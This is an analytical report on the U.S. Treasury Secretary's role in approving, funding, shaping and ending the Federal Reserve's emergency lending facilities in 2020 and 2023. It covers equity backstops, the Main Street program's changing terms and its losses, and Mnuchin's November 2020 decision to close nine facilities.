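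Besides the time spent building the vehicles, the Fed and the Treasury needed time to settle how much equity the Treasury would invest and what losses it would cover. Vehicles that used CARES Act money also had to meet conditions set by Congress, such as admitting only companies with significant operations and most of their employees in the United States. The Fed had announced its corporate bond and asset-backed facilities on 23 March, four days before the President signed the law. On 29 March, the Federal Reserve Board was still describing companies that would be ineligible because they expected aid under "pending federal legislation". The asset-backed facility reused an old design and still was not quick. Its dates don't show how much of the delay came from negotiating with the Treasury and how much from adjusting to the new law.

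For some markets, the announcement mattered more than the opening date. The Fed expected the commercial paper facility to work largely by reassuring investors, who would lend again if they knew that companies could later sell new paper to the Fed. Boyarchenko (2022), in *The Commercial Paper Funding Facility*, reports that the facility bought only $4.285 billion of paper in total, in a market of about $1.1 trillion. Companies also issued nearly twice as much in bonds from March through September 2020 as in the same months of 2019, though the Fed's two corporate bond facilities bought nothing before 12 May. Lower interest rates must have helped bond issuance too.

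If much of a lending program's effect comes from its announcement, a day spent waiting for Treasury approval does more harm than a day spent setting up the lending vehicle, because it delays the announcement. In 2020 the waits for approval were short, and the long delays came after investors already knew what the Fed intended to do. This reasoning doesn't apply to a small manufacturer that needed a loan in April and could not sell bonds.

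### The Main Street dispute

The Main Street program is the only one of these programs that officials are known to have said was delayed by disagreement between the Fed and the Treasury. Under it, banks would lend to small and mid-sized businesses and sell most of each loan to a vehicle set up by the Fed. The Fed said in March 2020 that it would create the program, formally announced it on 9 April and began accepting loans on 6 July.

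Current and former officials told the Wall Street Journal that disagreement between the Treasury and the Fed over how generous the loan terms should be had slowed the program's start. The Week's *Treasury, Fed reportedly disagree over how much risk government should take* summarizes the Journal's report and includes Mnuchin's reply. Mnuchin did not accept that disagreement was the cause, and said the two sides had run into "even more levels of complexity that required considerable thought". Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, which ran the program, said it was not exactly what he would have designed, but that the two sides had worked together well.

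The officials who blamed disagreement were anonymous, and some at the Fed were frustrated with the Treasury. Mnuchin had an obvious interest in denying any disagreement. But there is public evidence that an important term was still changing well after the program was announced. At a Senate hearing on 19 May, 40 days after the announcement, Mnuchin said the Treasury was now prepared to take some losses on the program, which AP called a turnaround. At the same hearing, Powell said he expected the program to be running by the end of the month, but it opened five weeks after that.

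Mnuchin's explanation also has support. The Fed asked for public comments twice, in April and June, and changed the terms each time, for example by lowering the minimum loan so that smaller firms could borrow. Officials told GAO that this was partly why the program did not take loans until July. The program also had to fit the lending practices of the private banks it depended on.

The program for states and cities was announced on the same day as Main Street, and was also new and used a special purpose vehicle, but it opened 41 days earlier. That gap is a reasonable upper limit on the delay the dispute caused. The actual delay was likely much shorter, because buying notes directly from governments is simpler than buying loans through banks. The asset-backed and new-bond facilities took about as long to open as Main Street, with no reported dispute.

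Mnuchin had approved the program by the time it was announced, so even if negotiating its terms caused a delay of several weeks, that was not a delay in getting formal approval. The approval requirement may still have contributed to any such delay, because a Secretary whose consent the Fed needs has a strong position in negotiating terms. But the Treasury was also covering the losses, which would have given it a say in the terms anyway.

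### One weekend in March 2023

The Fed created the Bank Term Funding Program much faster than any of the 2020 facilities. Depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on Thursday 9 March 2023, and regulators closed it the next day. Arseneau and colleagues, who work at the Fed, write that by the early hours of Sunday the available information pointed to a strong risk that runs would spread. The Board approved the program that day with Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen's consent, and it was open on Monday morning.

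Yellen's approval of the program was one of several decisions that Sunday. The Federal Reserve (2023) lists the Board's approval of the program on the same day as its action on "systemic risk exceptions", which let the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation protect every depositor at the failed banks, regardless of account size. The exceptions required recommendations from the boards of the Corporation and the Fed, then a decision by the Secretary after consulting the President. If these authorities could agree on such a large step within a day, the need for Yellen's approval is unlikely to have delayed the lending program.

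The Fed saved time by running the program on the discount window's systems. Reserve Banks automatically created an account in the new program for every bank that already had a discount window account for pledging collateral. A bank enrolled by sending a standard email, and if its collateral and documents were in order, it could have the money in as little as 15 minutes. Banks that had never prepared to use the discount window had to take more steps.

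The Fed also delayed some of the checking. Banks could pledge only collateral they had owned on 12 March, but they did not have to certify this until 18 August, five months after the program opened. The delay does not seem to have cost the Fed anything, since its *Periodic Report* (2025) records no losses on the program.

The timing also helped. The worst of the run came on a Thursday and Friday, so officials had a weekend to agree before banks reopened. The Board likewise approved the two corporate bond facilities of 2020 on a Sunday and announced them on Monday. Waiting a day for a signature does little harm over a weekend but could do a great deal on a Thursday, when depositors can still withdraw their money.

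### Keyholders who got along

All these approvals came from Secretaries who had good reason to cooperate with the Fed. Mnuchin and Powell were friends who had breakfast together weekly and had similar careers in finance, and Mnuchin had advised President Trump to choose Powell. Yellen had chaired the Fed before she ran the Treasury. Trump, however, had likened Powell to an "enemy", and a Secretary who shared that view might have taken much longer to sign, or refused. The quick approvals in 2020 and 2023 are therefore evidence of how the rule works when the keyholders trust each other, and they come from only two episodes.

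We also cannot know what the Fed would have done alone. The public documents give the day of an approval but rarely the hour, and they do not show when staff first raised an idea with Treasury officials or which ideas they dropped because they expected the Treasury to refuse.

The closest thing to a test is the Fed's other lending in the spring of 2020. The legal scholar Lev Menand, in *The Federal Reserve and the 2020 Economic and Financial Crisis* (2021), finds that the Fed lent over $1 trillion to financial firms other than banks in less than a month, mostly outside Section 13(3). It did this by buying securities from the firms under agreements to sell them back later. These agreements work like loans, but the Fed treats them as open market operations, which do not need the Treasury Secretary's approval. Menand argues that the Federal Reserve Act does not allow the Fed to lend in this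 way. If he is right, the Fed avoided any delay on most of that money by skipping an approval that the law required.

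## What did the Treasury's money add to its signature?

Besides approving the Fed's emergency lending, the Treasury agreed to absorb the first losses in most of the 2020 facilities, under Mnuchin, and in the 2023 bank program, under Yellen. This arrangement is known as an equity backstop. Lawyers and economists still disagree about whether the Fed could have lent without it.

### How an equity backstop works

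Section 13(3) lets Reserve Banks lend, but not buy bonds or commercial paper outright. Scott explains that the Fed gets around this by having a special purpose vehicle do the buying. The vehicle is also a convenient place to put the Treasury's money. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Statements* for the Main Street vehicle set out the terms, which the following example illustrates with round numbers.

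1. The Reserve Bank sets up the vehicle as a company and manages it. The Treasury joins as the other owner and puts in a stake of, say, $10 billion.
2. The company holds the stake in reserve. In Main Street about 85 percent of it went into overnight Treasury securities, so the Treasury in effect borrowed most of its own money back. The rest stayed in cash at the New York Fed.
3. The Reserve Bank lends the company money up to a cap, which is a multiple of the stake. At ten times the stake, the cap is $100 billion. The Fed's loan is senior, meaning that the Reserve Bank has first claim on everything the company owns, including the stake.
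4. The company uses the Fed's money to buy loans or bonds.
5. As borrowers pay, the company covers its costs and repays the Reserve Bank. The Treasury then gets back what remains of its stake, with the interest it has earned. If there is still money left, the Treasury takes 90 percent of it and the Reserve Bank 10 percent.

Suppose the company has bought the full $100 billion of loans. It then owns $110 billion of assets, the loans plus the Treasury's $10 billion stake. Ignoring interest and fees for now, if 4 percent of the loans are worthless, the company has $106 billion. It repays the Fed's $100 billion and returns $6 billion to the Treasury, which loses $4 billion while the Fed loses nothing. If 12 percent are worthless, the company has $98 billion, and all of it goes to the Fed. The Treasury loses its whole $10 billion and the Fed loses $2 billion.

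The Fed begins to lose money when the loss rate passes the stake divided by the loans, which here is 10 percent. Without the cap, the company could buy $200 billion of loans on the same stake, and the threshold would fall to 5 percent. The two corporate bond facilities had a cap of ten times the Treasury's planned stake. Main Street's cap was eight times, because its loans were riskier, which put its threshold at 12.5 percent. Scott notes that the commercial paper and money market fund facilities of March 2020 had no cap, so nothing limited how much they could lend against the Treasury's stake. In practice, interest and fees raise the threshold, since they cover losses before the stake does.

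The Treasury can cover a lending facility's losses even when the facility has no special purpose vehicle. The money market fund facility lent directly to banks, which bought assets from the funds and could hand over those assets instead of repaying. With no company to invest in, the Treasury promised to cover up to $10 billion of losses.

Mnuchin and Powell described the stake as something the Fed could "lever up". Mnuchin said the Fed could lend about $4 trillion with $454 billion from Congress. George Selgin of the Cato Institute thinks this language is misleading because it likens the Fed to an ordinary bank. A commercial bank needs more capital before it can lend more, but the Fed creates the dollars it lends and could have lent $4 trillion with no stake. Lending ten times the stake means only that the Treasury will bear losses up to 10 percent of the amount lent. Selgin adds that whether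 the Fed or the Treasury funds a loan hardly matters to the government's finances as a whole. The main difference is that only the Treasury's borrowing counts toward the federal debt.

### From a refused $10 billion to an appropriation of $454 billion

In 2008 the Fed wanted Treasury money more often than it got it. *Of Last Resort*, a paper by Steven Kelly of the Yale Program on Financial Stability, traces the history, and he explains it in a Mercatus Center interview, *Steven Kelly on the Challenges of Treasury Equity Funding for 13(3) Facilities* (2025). When the Fed lent to Bear Stearns and later to AIG, the only money the Treasury had available was the Exchange Stabilization Fund. The Secretary controls this fund, which then held about $50 billion and is legally meant to keep exchange rates stable. The Treasury's lawyers decided that neither rescue qualified. That autumn they let Secretary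 Paulson pledge the whole fund to guarantee money market funds, but Congress then barred the Treasury from doing so again.

The Fed's next request was for its first commercial paper facility. It planned to buy some paper backed by loans or other assets, and some backed only by the promise of the company that issued it, typically a highly rated one such as General Electric. The Fed's lawyers doubted that Section 13(3) allowed a purchase with no security, so the Fed asked for $10 billion from the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the rescue fund that Congress had just created. Paulson supported the facility but refused the request because he did not want it to be the first use of the new money.

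The Fed instead got its security by charging issuers of unsecured paper an extra 100 basis points, or one percentage point, and pooling the proceeds to cover defaults by any of them. On $100 billion of paper, the charge would raise $1 billion in a year, far less than the $10 billion Paulson had withheld. Kelly describes this as moving from 0 percent secured to 1 percent. Fed officials saw the problem as purely legal and thought the unsecured paper was the safer of the two kinds because a whole company backed it.

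Paulson did agree to a backstop in November 2008, when the Treasury committed $20 billion of the rescue fund to cover losses on a planned $200 billion facility for asset-backed securities. This was the first equity backstop of the kind used later. Bernanke and other Fed officials said they expected no losses for the Treasury or the Fed even if the economy did much worse than forecast. Private firms could also provide such protection, and according to Selgin, JPMorgan Chase and AIG affiliates agreed to take the first losses on the vehicles that held assets from the Bear Stearns and AIG rescues. The Fed never needed any of this protection. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Fed lost nothing on its Section 13(3) loans in that crisis and earned more than $30 billion.

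On 17 March 2020 the Fed reopened the commercial paper facility, this time with $10 billion from the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund. That money put the risk of default on the government, and companies no longer paid a surcharge to insure against it. The two versions of the facility are unusually easy to compare because the companies' paper had much the same legal weakness in both years, though Congress had tightened the law in between.

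Ten days later the CARES Act appropriated $454 billion for the Treasury to invest in Fed facilities or support them in other ways. In March 2023 the Treasury pledged another $25 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund for the bank program. Kelly says this pledge appears in press releases but not on the fund's balance sheet.

### What the Treasury committed, invested and lost

The Treasury committed $195 billion of CARES Act money to the Fed's facilities but invested only $102.5 billion, which supported about $41 billion of lending. The table combines figures from Scott and GAO, in billions of dollars. The row for states, cities and asset-backed securities is the total minus the first two rows.

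| Program | Treasury committed | Treasury invested | Cap on lending | Loans and purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds (two facilities) | 75 | 37.5 | 750 | 14.3 |
| Main Street (five facilities) | 75 | 37.5 | 600 | 16.6 |
| States and cities, and asset-backed securities | 45 | 27.5 | 600 | 10.1 |
| Total | 195 | 102.5 | 1,950 | 41.0 |

The Treasury also had $11.5 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund invested in the commercial paper and money market fund facilities, which it had backed before the CARES Act.

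The caps allowed the Fed to lend ten dollars for each dollar the Treasury committed, but it lent about 40 cents for each dollar the Treasury invested. In the Main Street program, the Treasury's stake was more than twice the size of the loans, so the Fed would have been repaid even if every borrower had defaulted. About $350 billion of the appropriation was never at risk in these programs. The low volume was partly a success, since announcements alone had calmed some markets, but it also meant that 2020 did not test whether the stakes were big enough.

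GAO found that by 30 September 2025 the Fed had returned about $100.5 billion of the $102.5 billion the Treasury had invested. Every program except Main Street had shut down by February 2024, so the remaining $2 billion or so must have been Main Street's, and the other vehicles must have repaid their stakes in full.

Main Street is the one program with sizable losses. By early January 2026, borrowers had repaid 70 percent of its 1,830 loans in full. The program had written off 11 percent of the loans and sold 6 percent back to the banks that made them, for an average of about 50 cents per dollar still owed. Nearly all of the rest were technically in default because the borrowers had missed the final payment, which was 70 percent of the principal.

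The Federal Reserve reported in August 2026 that the program's credit losses had reached about $2.1 billion, net of later recoveries. That is close to 13 percent of what it lent, almost exactly the loss rate its designers had provided for. If Main Street had lent its full $600 billion and lost money at the same rate, it would have lost around $76 billion before counting interest and fees, compared with a Treasury commitment of $75 billion. The comparison is rough because a program that large would have had different borrowers, but it suggests that a stake of one-eighth was a reasonable size for these loans.

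The Fed lost nothing, since the Main Street vehicle finished repaying the Fed's loan in January 2026. The Treasury's result depends on whether one counts the interest it paid to itself, because the vehicle kept most of the Treasury's stake in Treasury securities. With that interest included, the Treasury's share of the vehicle's accumulated profit was $490 million at the end of 2025, despite the vehicle's loss of about $419 million that year. By July 2026 the vehicle had earned $832 million on its pooled investments, mostly from the stake. Without the interest from the Treasury, Main Street would have lost a few hundred million dollars overall. The final figure will depend on what the last borrowers pay.

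The Fed also gave the vehicle a hidden subsidy. It fixed the interest on each loan to the vehicle at the rate it was paying banks on their reserves that day, which was 0.1 percent. Main Street's borrowers paid floating rates, and their median rate rose from about 3 percent to about 8.5 percent by the end of 2023. The vehicle kept the difference between what they paid and what it owed the Fed. In 2024 it paid the Fed $5 million in interest, when at that year's market rates it would have owed a couple of hundred million dollars. Main Street's losses would have looked worse if the Fed had charged the vehicle what the money cost the Fed.

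### Did the Fed need the money?

Section 13(3) doesn't mention a Treasury stake, so the legal argument is about collateral. The older of two relevant tests requires loans to be "secured to the satisfaction" of the Reserve Bank. Kelly says the Fed has taken this to mean it must expect to be repaid in most circumstances. The Fed may lose money on a loan, as long as it didn't expect to when it made the loan. If it lends $100 and expects $80 back, the other $20 is a grant, and making grants is up to Congress.

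On this reading, the Treasury's money would let the Fed take more risk. If the Treasury put in $50 billion, the Fed could make loans on which it expected to lose $50 billion and still expect to get its own money back.

The second test is the 2010 clause on protecting taxpayers from losses, which Selgin also cites. Scott argues that it largely explains the backstops of 2020. The commercial paper facility had no real collateral. The money market fund facility was secured only by the assets that banks had bought from the funds, some of them unsecured, and it had no claim on the banks if those assets failed. Many of the small businesses that Main Street was meant to help have no collateral to pledge. In each case, Scott says, the Treasury's money stood in for the missing collateral.

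The pattern of the backstops fits his explanation fairly well. The facility for securities dealers, announced on the same day as the commercial paper facility, got no Treasury money. The dealers had pledged real collateral and were liable for the whole loan. The facility for lenders to small businesses also got no Treasury money, and its collateral was loans that the government had guaranteed.

Other writers, not all of them independent, share Scott's view that the money mattered. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, which Scott led, concludes in *Revising the Legal Framework for Non-Bank Emergency Lending* (2021) that the Dodd-Frank restrictions left the Fed unable to provide risky credit alone, and that it needed the Treasury's financial backing as well as its approval. Clarida and Judge (2025), in *Emergency Lending by the Federal Reserve*, say that equity funding "made certain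 facilities possible". Richard Clarida was the Fed's vice chair in 2020 and voted on them. "Possible" may mean lawful, or acceptable to governors who were nervous about losses.

Kelly thinks the Fed could have met the standard without the Treasury's money. In 2008 the Fed's lawyers accepted a pool of surcharges as sufficient security for unsecured paper. Since 2010 the law has required every facility to serve a broad group of borrowers, and so to have a pool. One firm's default is unlikely to ruin a facility that lends to many. In April 2020 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the CARES Act facilities would cost the government nothing on balance, because income would roughly cover losses. Kelly argues that if the Treasury did not expect to lose money, the Fed didn't need its protection.

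Kelly's argument about pooling holds only if the Fed charges enough to cover the losses it expects. Pooling makes losses more predictable, but it does not make them smaller on average. If unsecured loans fail 5 percent of the time, a facility with a thousand borrowers will lose about 5 percent, while a facility with ten could lose much more or much less. The 2008 pool worked because issuers paid a premium into it, but the 2020 commercial paper facility had dropped the surcharge. The penalty rate that the law requires could also cover expected losses, though a rate high enough for the weakest borrowers might drive away the rest.

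Main Street offers some evidence on this. By July 2026 its loans had brought in about $2.8 billion in interest and fees, against $2.1 billion of losses so far. The vehicle also had running costs, and in the spring of 2026 it still had $667 million set aside for further losses. So a large pool of risky loans came close to paying for itself, though with nearly free funding from the Fed and after the Treasury had pressed for strict terms. In April 2020, with much of the economy closed, a governor could reasonably have doubted that the loans would do this well.

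Scott's account also has a difficulty, because the 2010 clause protects taxpayers and the Treasury's stake is taxpayers' money. In the example above, when 4 percent of the loans fail, the backstop moves a $4 billion loss from the Fed to the Treasury, and the public loses the same amount either way. Selgin's theory, that the Fed may lose what Congress has provided for it to lose, avoids this problem for the CARES Act money, because Congress had voted on it. The theory works less well for the Exchange Stabilization Fund money of March 2020 and 2023, which Congress had not set aside for this purpose.

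The Fed does not seem to have treated the Treasury's stake as permission to expect losses. Randal Quarles, one of its two vice chairs in 2020, told the Senate that the law required the Fed to expect its borrowers to repay, and that the terms of the Main Street lending program reflected this. The Treasury had committed $75 billion to that program, so the money appears to have reassured the Fed without loosening its standard much.

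Kelly's argument is strongest for the 2023 bank program. A bank might borrow $100 against bonds that would sell for $70. If the bank failed, the Fed could sell the bonds and claim the remaining $30 from the bank's other assets, ahead of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The program lent about $165 billion at its peak. The Treasury's $25 billion was not calculated to match the gap between the loans and the bonds' market value, and Kelly says the request for the money was "almost muscle memory".

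He advises the Fed to ask the Treasury only for its signature, unless the Treasury agrees in advance that it does not expect all of its money back. Without that agreement, taking the money gives the Fed little protection it needs and gives the Secretary another way to influence the terms. This seems right for facilities with good collateral. But the Fed's lawyers had real doubts about unsecured lending in 2008, even before Congress made the collateral rule stricter. A Treasury stake addresses those doubts more simply than a pool of premiums, though the statute does not say that a stake is enough.

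### Menand's objections to the 2020 facilities

If Lev Menand is right, the Fed's lending programs had legal problems beyond collateral. In *Unappropriated Dollars* (2020), he examined 14 programs that the Fed had set up by May 2020, including some outside Section 13(3). The CARES Act provided for Treasury investment in ten of them, and he found that each of those ten conflicted with at least one of three provisions that Congress had left in force.

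One provision requires emergency lending to be for the purpose of "providing liquidity to the financial system". Menand argues that buying the debts of cities and manufacturers instead supports the rest of the economy directly. Another provision requires evidence that borrowers cannot get adequate credit from banks. In 1932 the Board enforced this by making applicants list every bank that had turned them down, with dates and reasons. The facility that bought existing corporate bonds could hardly do anything similar. It bought them from investors rather than the issuing companies, so it was unclear who the borrower was. It also bought shares in bond funds, which do not borrow in this way.

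The remaining provision is the law that governs the Exchange Stabilization Fund, the source of the money. It lets the Secretary deal in securities in ways consistent with stable exchange rates. Menand thinks it does not let the Secretary cover losses on commercial paper or money market fund assets.

He nonetheless concludes that the CARES Act allowed the lending. Congress had described these facilities, voted money for them, and lifted the ban on guaranteeing money market funds. Those provisions would be meaningless if the Fed could not lend. He objects that Congress changed the rules without admitting it. On this account, the Treasury's stake mattered more because an act of Congress came with it than because it could absorb losses.

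Under the CARES Act, the requirements of Section 13(3) on collateral, taxpayer protection and solvency still apply. Verret (2023) argues that the 2020 lending violated some of the restrictions Congress adopted in 2010.

If the CARES Act made the backstops lawful, their timing matters. Mnuchin pledged the first $10 billion on 17 March 2020, ten days before the act became law. Yellen pledged $25 billion from the same fund in 2023, more than two years after Congress had taken back most of the CARES Act money, and no new law supported her pledge. Menand's objection about exchange rates seems to apply to all $25 billion.

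## How did the Treasury use its consent to shape and end programs?

Mnuchin approved all 13 facilities that the Fed set up in 2020, but by most accounts he held several of them to less risk than the Fed wanted. In November he ended nine of the 13 over the Fed's objection.

### How a veto becomes a say over terms

The Secretary can withhold approval over any detail of a facility. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation argues that the Fed is unlikely to abandon a program during a crisis just because it dislikes the Treasury's terms, so the Secretary can in effect "dictate the design, terms or duration" of a facility.

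The Secretary can limit a program's cost but probably can't dictate its terms. Suppose the governors want a program that they expect to cost the Treasury $20 billion in losses. The Secretary wants one that costs nothing, but would accept a cost of up to $10 billion rather than have no program. If the Fed could make one final offer, it would propose a $10 billion program and the Secretary would sign. In practice, the Secretary can keep sending the proposal back and asking for a cheaper one. The Fed would rather have the free program than none, so the two sides will settle somewhere between zero and $10 billion, depending on which can wait longer.

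If the Secretary were more generous than the governors, they could hold the program back in the same way by refusing to vote for it. So a two-key rule favors whichever keyholder wants to lend less, which in 2020 seems to have been Mnuchin. In his Mercatus Center interview, Kelly draws on a book by the journalist Nick Timiraos, who found that the governors disagreed about how generous the facilities should be. They never had to settle the argument, because all of them were willing to go further than Mnuchin.

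Scott doubts that the governors could have used their own veto to get better terms, because of the reaction they would have faced from the Treasury and the President if they had blocked the administration's program during a crisis. A Secretary who blocked lending in a panic would also risk blame. That risk was greatest in mid-March 2020, when markets were plunging and Mnuchin approved the commercial paper facility on the day the governors voted for it. By late April the bond markets had begun to recover, so he risked less by holding out over Main Street.

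### Has a Secretary refused since 2010?

In the Mercatus Center interview, Kelly discusses the facilities of 2008, 2020 and 2023 but mentions no new one that a Treasury Secretary rejected after 2010. The closest thing to a refusal is Mnuchin's November 2020 decision not to extend nine existing facilities.

The lack of refusals could mean that Secretaries agreed with whatever the Fed proposed, or that the Fed proposed only what it knew the Secretary would sign. Mnuchin and Powell spoke so often that the Fed would have heard of an objection long before it sent over any forms, and a program dropped at that stage would leave no public trace. Kelly says that even in 2008, when the Fed did not need the Secretary's signature, it considered supporting the market for state and city debt but decided that the politics were too risky.

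The terms of the facilities that Mnuchin did approve are better evidence of his influence, especially where the Fed published more than one version.

### Main Street's changing terms

The Fed published terms for the Main Street program on 9 April 2020 and changed them three times. *Federal Reserve Announces Changes to Main Street Lending Program* (2020), a client note from the law firm Covington, compares the first two versions in detail.

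| Term | 9 April | 30 April | 8 June | 30 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest new loan | $1 million | $500,000 | $250,000 | $100,000 |
| Interest above a benchmark rate | 2.5 to 4 points | 3 points | 3 points | 3 points |
| Length of loan | 4 years | 4 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Years before principal is due | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of loan the bank keeps | 5% | 5% or 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Size limits (employees; revenue) | 10,000; $2.5 billion | 15,000; $5 billion | 15,000; $5 billion | 15,000; $5 billion |
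| Existing loans from the bank need a "pass" rating | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Borrower certifies it can pay its debts for 90 days | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Federal Reserve (2020) described the changes in the 30 April version as an expansion, made in response to more than 2,200 letters from the public. Larger firms could now borrow, as could firms that wanted smaller loans. But a firm now had to count its affiliates' employees and revenue toward the size limits, and Covington expected this to reduce the number of eligible borrowers significantly. The Fed also told banks to assess each borrower's finances, and if a firm already had a loan from the bank at the end of 2019, the bank had to have rated that loan the equivalent of a "pass".

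The new solvency certificate was stricter than the Fed's own rule, which covers the past 90 days. A Main Street borrower had to certify that it had a reasonable basis to believe that, with the loan, it could meet its obligations for the next 90 days and would not file for bankruptcy in that time. A hotel that had paid its bills until the pandemic closed it might pass the Fed's usual test but be unable to certify this.

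Scott attributes the stricter certificate to the Treasury because he sees no reason for the Fed to demand more than its own rule did. This is plausible, but he cites no document showing who asked for it. Fed officials would also have had reason to want a promise about the future from businesses that had just lost most of their customers.

The timing supports him somewhat, since in late April, just before the stricter terms came out, Mnuchin told reporters that his "base case scenario" was to recover the Treasury's money. If Congress had wanted him to lose it all, he said, it would have provided grants. Kelly thinks Mnuchin feared that lenders would use the programs to pass old debts to the government, and that he wanted to match the profit the Treasury had made on its bank investments after 2008.

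Less than three weeks after Mnuchin's turnaround in the Senate on 19 May, the Federal Reserve (2020) cut the share that banks had to keep of loans to more indebted firms from 15 percent to 5 percent, which moved more of the risk onto the Treasury's stake. The timing is consistent with the Treasury having been the obstacle, though the Fed was also responding to complaints from banks and borrowers.

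Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed described the process as ordinary bargaining, saying that in any negotiation "there are going to be compromises that are made" (PYMNTS, *Fights Over Loan Terms Delayed Main Street Lending Program*).

The administration may also have pushed for looser terms to help its friends. BailoutWatch (2020), a watchdog site, alleges that Trump administration officials met oil and gas executives after 9 April and lobbied for changes to Main Street's requirements. At a hearing in August, Bharat Ramamurti, a member of the Congressional Oversight Commission, pressed Rosengren about this. The 30 April version admitted larger and more indebted companies, but firms in many industries would have wanted the same changes, so we can't tell from the terms alone whether the allegation is true. If it is true, the need for Treasury approval gave an industry a second place to lobby,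 closer to the White House than the Fed is.

### Harder terms for cities than for companies

The Municipal Liquidity Facility bought short-term notes from states, counties with at least 500,000 people and cities with at least 250,000. Each borrower paid a fixed margin that depended on its credit rating and was generally larger than in normal times, according to Powell's written testimony in the Senate Banking Committee's *The Quarterly CARES Act Report to Congress* (2021), the record of a hearing on 1 December 2020. The facility for existing corporate bonds, by contrast, paid fair market value.

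The comparison is inexact because the corporate facility bought existing bonds from investors, while the municipal one bought new notes from governments. But a company could benefit from a stronger market for its bonds without applying for anything or paying the Fed a higher rate. Cities and states had no such program for their existing bonds.

Risk does not explain the difference. Kelly points out in the Mercatus Center interview that municipal borrowers default less often than companies with the same credit rating. The Treasury and the Fed seem to have agreed that municipal loans were safer. They planned a $35 billion stake for up to $500 billion of municipal notes, enough to cover losses of 7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the corporate bond facilities.

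Kelly calls the harder terms a political decision. He says that Mnuchin did not want to finance local governments and was very unhappy when New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the city's subways, borrowed from the facility. By 25 November the facility had bought only two issues of notes, worth $1.7 billion, about a third of 1 percent of its cap.

Some of the caution may have been the Fed's own. Its emergency lending has to carry a penalty rate, so it could not have offered cities their normal cost of borrowing. The Fed can also buy municipal debt of up to six months as an open market operation, without the Secretary's signature, but it does not do so. If only Mnuchin's terms had held the Fed back, it could have used this power for at least the shortest notes.

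### Did low lending mean success or bad terms?

The facilities that used CARES Act money had lent about $40.5 billion, or 2 percent of their combined caps, by the time the last of them stopped buying loans on 8 January 2021. Scott sees this low figure, together with the Congressional Budget Office's estimate that income would roughly offset losses, as a sign that the designers were avoiding credit risk. The Office published its estimate on 16 April 2020, two weeks before the Main Street terms became stricter, so it expected the programs to cost little even under the looser terms.

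According to Bloomberg (2020), the Fed argued that low use of some programs was a sign that they had worked. There is good evidence from the bond markets that announcements alone reassured investors. Powell told the Senate Banking Committee that the extra interest investors demanded on highly rated corporate bonds fell substantially between 23 March and 6 April, before either corporate facility opened. By late November companies had issued more than $1.6 trillion of bonds since the spring, and nobody had inquired about the facility for new bonds. State and local governments had issued about $275 billion of bonds since late March, at interest rates near historic lows.

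The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation accepts this explanation for bonds, citing a Cleveland Fed working paper on the municipal market and the Committee's own earlier study of the corporate and asset-backed facilities. These studies can separate the effect of the announcements from the effect of lending because the announcements came weeks before the first purchases. They are less able to separate the announcements' effect from that of other actions in the same weeks, such as the Fed's interest rate cuts and Congress's passage of the CARES Act.

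The Committee rejects the explanation for Main Street. Small and mid-sized firms borrow from banks and cannot sell bonds, so the program could help them only by lending. It lent little while credit conditions for these firms were getting worse. Apart from forgivable Paycheck Protection loans, bank lending to businesses shrank in 2020. The Committee blames the program's terms. Many needy firms could not meet the credit tests, and banks had to keep 5 percent of each loan with no protection against losses on that share.

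At the December hearing, Mnuchin gave senators a third explanation, that small businesses needed grants and could not qualify for Main Street loans. Republican Senator Patrick Toomey added that, according to business surveys, creditworthy borrowers had almost no unmet demand for credit. Both statements could be true of a program that turned away the firms in most trouble, because the Fed and the Treasury had decided who counted as creditworthy.

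Lending in the program's last weeks suggests that some eligible firms did want loans. By 30 October, according to the Federal Reserve (2020), Main Street had made almost 400 loans worth $3.7 billion. It had bought just under $6 billion by 25 November and about $16.5 billion by 8 January, so nearly two-thirds of its lending came in its last six weeks. The Wall Street Journal reported that many banks had not been interested for months, and that demand picked up only after news that the program would end.

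The deadline and the winter wave of infections are more likely causes of the surge than the lower minimum loan that the Fed announced on 30 October. The average loan was about $9 million both before and after that date, so small firms borrowing $100,000 cannot account for much of the increase. Either way, low use in the summer did not show that firms did not need the program. Use was low partly because banks were slow to join, and the terms that Mnuchin and the Fed negotiated were one reason for their reluctance.

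### How the Secretary ended nine facilities alone

Renewals also needed Mnuchin's consent, and the U.S. Treasury's *Statement from Secretary Steven T. Mnuchin on the Extension of Facilities* (2020) announced in July that he had approved extending several facilities by three months. By November the remaining question was what would happen after 31 December.

On 19 November, 16 days after President Trump lost the election, Mnuchin asked to extend four facilities that had not used CARES Act money by 90 days, in the U.S. Treasury's *Letter from Secretary Steven T. Mnuchin on the Status of Facilities* (2020). The other nine would stop lending at the end of the year, and the Fed was to return their unused $429 billion.

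Minutes later the Fed publicly disagreed, saying it would prefer that "the full suite of emergency facilities" remain as a backstop for an economy it called "still-strained and vulnerable" (Banking Dive, 2020). The next day Powell agreed to return the money, writing in *Letter from Chair Powell to Secretary Mnuchin regarding emergency lending facilities* (2020) that the CARES Act gave the Secretary "sole authority" over these investments. On 30 November, after a unanimous Board vote, Mnuchin approved extending the other four facilities to 31 March (Hannah Lang, *Fed, Treasury agree to extend four lending facilities to March 31*, *American Banker*, 2020).

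Mnuchin told senators that he had made the decision on legal rather than economic grounds. Section 4029 of the CARES Act ended the authority to make "new loans, loan guarantees, or other investments" on 31 December 2020, and he said he had helped write it. He argued that if the deadline did not cover the Fed's lending, he could have committed all the money in advance and let the facilities lend forever. Every Republican on the committee had signed a letter agreeing with his reading.

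Most outside lawyers who wrote about Mnuchin's claim that the law compelled him to close the facilities disagreed with it. Brookings' *What's next for the Treasury-Fed COVID-19 lending facilities* (2020) argues that the deadline applied to the Treasury's investments in the facilities, while the Fed's authority to lend came from a different law. Scott calls the claim "untrue". Mnuchin's own statements also weaken it. Senator Robert Menendez pointed out that in October the Treasury had told the Congressional Oversight Commission that the facilities were not needed, without claiming that the law required them to close. On the day of his letter, Mnuchin told Bloomberg that financial conditions were "quite strong" and that companies needed grants more than loans.

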